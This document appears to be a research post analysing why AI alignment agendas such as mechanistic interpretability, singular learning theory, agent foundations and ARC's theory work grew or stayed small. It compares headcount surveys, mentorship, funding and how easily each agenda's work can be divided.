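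Senior alignment researchers may have more direct control over who enters their field than the life scientists whose deaths Azoulay and colleagues studied. MATS, for example, asks established researchers to rate people who apply to mentor, and the field has only a few large funders and employers. But people in the field change jobs often, so few of them can count on holding such a position for decades. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that keeping people out could help a new field, where researchers need shared assumptions and methods to build on each other's work. They found the largest growth after a death in subfields that had been losing momentum, whereas many alignment agendas are only a few years old.

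It is hard to infer from these cases how quickly alignment research would respond to arrivals and departures. American patenting in the émigrés' fields did not peak until the 1950s and early 1960s, and most alignment agendas will have succeeded, failed or changed beyond recognition in much less time than that took. The co-authors' decline may have been slow partly because American research grants typically last three to five years, so losing a collaborator would hurt most when it was time to apply again. Alignment researchers start and finish projects much faster, and a departure might affect an agenda within months.

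The number of outsiders who could join also varies between agendas. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so even a narrow subfield had many people who could move into it. An agenda whose methods few outsiders know has almost nobody ready to join, so the work might stop if its leader left.

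## What the histories of particular agendas show

Alignment research has also had departures and arrivals. In 2024 Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), left to join the US government, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the field's oldest organisation, ended the theoretical research it was known for. A mathematician left a tenured post to work on alignment and later helped found an organisation that received a $160 million grant. These events are weaker evidence than a purge or a sudden death, because people moved partly in response to how they thought the research was going. But they happened to alignment agendas, some of which grew while others shrank or stayed tiny.

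### Two ways of counting people

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the consultancy Arb Research, estimates how many people work on each agenda. Its researchers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and covered the year to the end of November 2025. They treat a body of work as an agenda if it has similar methods, similar aims, or a recognisable circle of leaders and collaborators. Their estimates are in full-time equivalents, and the ranges can be as wide as 10 to 100.

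The same person can appear under several agendas, so adding up the estimates overstates the total. In the *Shallow review*, Neel Nanda appears under at least four. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have identical lists of names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 people. The names include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who are surely not working on either full-time. A reader from AE Studio, one of the groups covered, found that the review listed three of the group's papers under invented titles.

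*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts technical AI safety staff by organisation. Stephen McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find 70 organisations, estimated the staff of each from its website, and assigned each organisation to one category. The total came to 629 people, including 25 at organisations that had since closed. This method mostly avoids double counting, but it puts an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind under "miscellaneous" and omits a professor whose group doesn't call itself an AI safety group. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had about 18 technical staff, whereas McAleese had listed 10. McAleese's estimate that technical staff numbers grow by 21% a year is still a useful benchmark for individual agendas.

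Both methods favour agendas whose work is easy to see. Arb's researchers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems someone could already write a paper about. An agenda that divides easily into papers will therefore look bigger than an equally well-staffed one that doesn't.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms that a neural network has learned. One early discovery was the induction head, a circuit that makes a model more likely to write B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. A beginner can look for a circuit like this in a small open model, switch off the parts that seem responsible, and soon see whether the behaviour disappears. Someone else can study another behaviour without waiting for the result.

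Mechanistic interpretability began with a few people, above all Chris Olah, who is now at Anthropic. Neel Nanda worked with Olah there before leading a team at Google DeepMind. He has since supervised about 60 MATS fellows, and many others took only his training phase. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had at least 25 authors from more than a dozen companies, non-profits and universities.

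McAleese lists 122 people at ten organisations under interpretability, 40 of them at Anthropic. Six of the ten organisations started in 2024, and a year later those six employed 57 of the 122 people. Arb's researchers estimate that 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering neural networks and 50 to 100 on sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They list "everyone, roughly" as the funders of sparse coding.

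The ease of dividing the work fits this history well, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 language model in 2019, so outsiders could have run many of these experiments then, yet none of the ten organisations was founded before 2021. Olah and others first had to find methods worth copying, and companies and donors had to pay people to use them.

A shortage of mentors may have held the agenda back in those early years, when few people knew how to do the work. By late 2024, a shortage was a poor explanation for the agenda's limits, because MATS turned away many of the interpretability researchers who wanted to mentor.

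### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory comes from pure mathematics, so its growth is awkward for anyone who thinks that theoretical agendas stay small because nobody can divide the work. The theory describes models in which many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. Suppose that a model has seen *n* examples and could settle on either of two solutions. Each solution has an average loss *L*, which measures its errors, and a learning coefficient *λ*, which measures its complexity. An idealised learner prefers the solution with the lower value of

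*nL* + *λ* log *n*.

If a simple solution has *L* = 0.50 and *λ* = 10, and a complex one has *L* = 0.45 and *λ* = 40, the learner selects the simple one up to about 5,100 examples and the complex one after that. The *λ* log *n* term matters less as the data accumulate, because log *n* grows much more slowly than *n*. On this theory, a network may reorganise quite suddenly during training, and a researcher who knows when to look could detect a dangerous ability as it forms.

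Researchers can estimate the learning coefficient of a real network without proving a new theorem. One person can track it through the training of a small language model while another uses related methods to ask which training examples shaped a behaviour. A difficult theory has therefore given beginners something to measure. (Ordinary training only approximates the idealised learner, and critics dispute how much the theory reveals about it.)

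The agenda's main organisation, Timaeus, started in 2023 and focused mainly on research and research training. It ran online seminars, workshops and a chat server, and did outreach to universities. Two years later McAleese put its staff at eight. The *Shallow review* estimate of 10 to 50 people covers a wider area, including anyone who studies how structure develops during training, whatever theory they use.

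In June 2026, people from Timaeus and the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a non-profit called Sequent, which they later renamed Resolution. Its founders include Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, Daniel Murfet, who had left a tenured post in mathematics to work on the theory, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. According to *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026), they hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years.

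Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant to Resolution only six weeks after their first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The funder made $52 million of it, about a third, conditional on a combination of hiring success and computing needs.

Resolution's early growth depends more on finding people than money. At launch, its founders wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was one of the bottlenecks to spending the field's funds, and that they might make it worse by recruiting the same people. They don't plan to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentorship, and they acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers. If Resolution started with 20 people, it would need to grow by 41% a year to reach 40 in two years, or double every year to reach 80 in the same time. Some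 of the new staff will be engineers and administrators, but an organisation growing that fast has to recruit most of its senior researchers from elsewhere.

The shortage of senior people thus explains the most recent part of this history better than problem structure does. But not all of Resolution's growth is in singular learning theory. Its founders also want to work on game theory, scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check) and other areas. Each area will have a research director with substantial control over hiring. Someone who favours the structure view could fairly point out that the only separate figure for Timaeus is still eight people, while the other nine interpretability organisations had 114 between them.

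### Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's agenda also starts from mathematics but has remained tiny. McAleese dates Kosoy's group, CORAL, to 2017 and puts its staff at two. The *Shallow review* estimates three full-time researchers and names Kosoy, Gergely Szűcs and someone who writes as Diffractor.

Kosoy has had a stream at MATS, but there appears to be no public count of the fellows who stayed with the agenda. Arb's list of names suggests at most two. Diffractor was already publishing on the agenda with Kosoy in 2020, before MATS existed, so the maximum is probably one, unless Arb's researchers missed former fellows who work on it part-time.

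Even a precise count would reveal little about retention. If ten fellows had gone through the stream and one had stayed and become a mentor, a 95% confidence interval for the agenda's retention would run from 0.3% to 45%. In the growth model's base case, an agenda shrinks if it retains less than 2.5% of its trainees and doubles in under two years if it retains 45%, so one success in ten is compatible with either outcome.

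The agenda's small size also counts against it less than it seems to. If it had started with one person in 2017 and grown by 21% a year, like technical AI safety as a whole, it would have had four or five people by 2025. About two more successful recruits would have brought it to that size.

Kosoy cancelled a planned mentorship programme because nobody funded it, so lack of money may explain part of this history. But the agenda has had at least four funders, including Coefficient Giving and AISI, so money was available for research even when it wasn't for training. An agenda in that position can keep its current researchers for years without gaining new ones.

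The kinds of problems each agenda offered probably mattered too. Kosoy wanted applicants who had already proved original theorems, which rules out most people entering alignment. Timaeus could offer newcomers experiments as well as proofs. But Kosoy also listed nine topics for newcomers, which counts against this explanation because it suggests that several people with the necessary training could have worked on the agenda at once.

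### Agent foundations at MIRI and around John Wentworth

For years MIRI was the main home of agent foundations. McAleese lists ten technical researchers at MIRI, out of 18 people at organisations classed under agent foundations. When MIRI ended its research in 2024, eight remained: five at Dovetail, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal.

MIRI itself stayed open. McAleese also lists it among non-technical organisations, with five people working on advocacy from 2024. In a strategy update that January, MIRI said it had become more pessimistic about technical research paying off in time unless policy slowed AI development, and was putting policy and communications first. It evidently still had money but no longer wanted to spend as much of it on this research.

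Some of the researchers had not given up on the approach. Arb's team lists Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, both formerly at MIRI, among the agent foundations researchers for 2025, and Demski has since taken MATS fellows. Funded places at MIRI therefore disappeared while some of the people who could mentor were still available.

A loss of belief doesn't explain why the agenda was so small to begin with. After championing agent foundations for about a decade, MIRI had only ten technical researchers. This may be partly because the work is hard to divide. MIRI may also have set a very high bar for hiring, or had trouble finding people who could meet it. Staff numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

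John Wentworth leads a related line of work on natural abstractions, studying whether different minds that learn about the same world tend to form the same concepts. If they do, people might be able to find familiar concepts inside an AI and check what it is aiming for. The *Shallow review* estimates that 1 to 10 people work on this agenda. It also lists Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell under a separate agenda that uses mathematical models to predict how powerful AI systems will behave, so the two estimates overlap.

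No public data exist on how many juniors Wentworth has trained or how many stayed. Outside opinion could be limiting work like this, as it did when MATS dropped two mentors of theoretical research on its committee's advice. But the agenda may also be small because newcomers have to learn so many of one person's ideas before they can contribute.

### ARC before and after Paul Christiano left

In 2023 ARC's theory team consisted of Christiano, Mark Xu, Jacob Hilton and up to three temporary researchers. The temporary researchers came for one to three months, and ARC expected to offer permanent jobs to about half of them. ARC paused hiring in January 2024, a few months before Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Hilton took over as executive director.

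By McAleese's count, the number of permanent researchers at ARC other than Christiano rose from two in 2023 to four in 2025. If ARC had depended on Christiano to supervise everyone, it should have shrunk after he left. Christiano returned in 2026, and ARC's staff page now lists him, Hilton and three people who have joined the permanent team since 2023. Counting Christiano, ARC grew from three researchers to five, or about 17% a year, only slightly slower than the field.

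The research also seems to have sped up while Christiano was away. On ARC's blog, someone who first interned there in 2022 wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen. Much of that progress came from the matching sampling principle, an idea about how to predict what a network will do.

The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on many inputs and count. This fails for very rare disasters, because nobody could run enough tests to notice an AI doing something catastrophic on one input in 10^30. But if a catastrophe required three independent things to go wrong, and researchers could show from the network's internal workings that each happens on fewer than one input in 10^10, they would know that all three happen together on fewer than one in 10^30.

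ARC conjectures that, for any given type of network, some method of calculating from the weights is on average at least as accurate as testing the network with the same amount of computing. It already has such a method for one simple type of network. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates the distribution of values in each layer from that of the layer before.

This turned part of ARC's agenda into work that many people can do at once. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer calls this work "extremely parallelizable". ARC can ask one academic to extend the method to transformers, the networks behind language models, and another to study Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer. Someone else could study a system from condensed-matter physics.

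In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist describes the change as a newcomer saw it. The physicist had known ARC for an earlier idea about getting an AI to report what it knows, and had struggled to see what experiments would follow from it. During the physicist's two-week visit in late 2025, ARC offered small projects suited to a background in statistical physics, and the visitor found the problems "astonishingly concrete".

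Other parts of the agenda still can't be split into work for outsiders. Winer writes that handling real-world data has become a series of well-defined questions, but they require too much background for outsiders until ARC breaks them into smaller pieces. Deciding what an AI should be aligned to requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of the rest of alignment, and Winer thinks few people have both. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but Winer doubts that anyone there can yet explain how.

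Of the five histories, ARC's is the best evidence that a small team can change a problem's structure. It is weaker evidence that senior people don't matter. Hilton was already experienced, and Christiano was not completely absent, since ARC's blog lists joint work with him from before his return. Christiano was also away for only about two years, whereas when life scientists died suddenly, their co-authors took three or four years to show a clear decline.

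ARC's size doesn't fit the structure view. It still has only five full-time researchers, although part of its work now divides easily. It may be expanding mainly through academics elsewhere, who aren't counted as its staff. Christiano may also not be giving ARC all of his time. He still advises the government, and in September 2026 he joined the boards of OpenAI and its non-profit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*.

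ARC also had a second team, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities and became the independent organisation METR in 2023. In 2025 McAleese counted 31 people at METR and four at ARC. The two teams had shared a founder and an institution, so this is about as close as alignment comes to a controlled comparison. The difference in size fits the structure view, because many people can design and run tests at the same time. But METR also had its own leader, Beth Barnes, and companies and governments wanted test results more than theorems.

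### The five agendas compared

The table leaves METR out of ARC's figures and Kosoy's group out of agent foundations.

| Agenda | Senior people at the start | Juniors trained | Trainees who now mentor in it | Funding | How easily the work divides | Size by agenda, 2025 | Size by organisation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | A few | About 60 by Nanda at MATS; total unknown | Unknown | AI companies and most large funders | Easily | 100–200 in reverse engineering; 50–100 in sparse coding | 114, without Google DeepMind |
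| Singular learning theory | A few | Unknown | Unknown | Several donors, then a share of Resolution's $160 million | Easily for measurements, less so for theory | 10–50, including related work | 8 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 1 | Unknown | Unknown, at most 2 | At least four funders, but none for a training programme | Partly | 3 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown since MIRI stopped | With difficulty | 1–10 in natural abstractions; no overall estimate | 6, after MIRI's 10 |
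| ARC's theory work | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly, and more easily since about 2025 | 1–10 | 4 |

The table's support for the structure view comes almost entirely from interpretability, which is by far the largest agenda and the easiest to divide. The other organisations have two to eight people, so a single grant or departure could change their order by size. The people who judged how easily each agenda divides already knew which agendas had grown. If Kosoy's agenda had attracted 50 people, the same judges might have taken its nine starting topics as proof that it was easy to divide.

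The table doesn't support the mentor view any better, because it has too little information on trainees to calculate any agenda's retention. Interpretability's large number of trainees could mean that mentors create growth, but it could also mean that growth came first and gave mentors more people to train.

The possible causes also tend to occur together. Work that is easy to divide produces results sooner, which helps attract funders. Companies can use some of the methods, so they create jobs. These attract applicants, some of whom become mentors. Interpretability has had all of these advantages since about 2021, and no similar agenda lacks just one of them.

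Senior people also choose which agendas to join. Christiano returned to ARC after its fastest year of progress since at least 2022, believing that the agenda was unusually promising. If ARC now grows quickly, his return will be part of the reason, but some of the growth might have happened anyway. Murfet's move raises the same problem, since few people would leave a tenured post for an agenda they expected to fail. This is less of a problem with the émigré chemists of the 1930s, who had little say in when they left Germany.

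The agendas with documented histories are also a biased sample. Arb's researchers keep a list of inactive agendas, which they call a graveyard, and none of those is in the table. Some may have failed despite having an able senior researcher and several juniors, while others may have ended because their only mentor took another job. An idea that only one person ever worked on would probably not be on Arb's list either.

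### Headcount and progress

The amount of work on interpretability is a poor guide to how close the field has come to its goals. The *Shallow review* lists 44 pieces of work on sparse coding in a single year, more than on any other interpretability agenda, but also several criticisms of sparse coding's main tool, the sparse autoencoder. One paper found that the tool could produce seemingly interpretable features even from a network with random weights. Another found that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features.

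In a late 2025 talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his team at Google DeepMind would now start from important safety problems in current models and check its progress on tasks with measurable results. The change shows how arbitrary an agenda's headcount can be. Arb's researchers treat pragmatic interpretability and reverse engineering as separate agendas, so a pivot like this shifts headcount from one to the other without anyone changing jobs.

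One of the leading teams in the largest agenda has turned away from complete reverse engineering, the goal that first attracted many people to the agenda. Their work was still useful, because they developed methods that the new work uses, and it may have taken many experiments to learn how hard the original goal was.

ARC is still pursuing a version of that goal and, by its own assessment, made its fastest progress with about four permanent researchers. But its most successful calculations apply on average to networks with random weights, and trained networks have structure that such calculations can miss. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify that structure and use it to correct the prediction.
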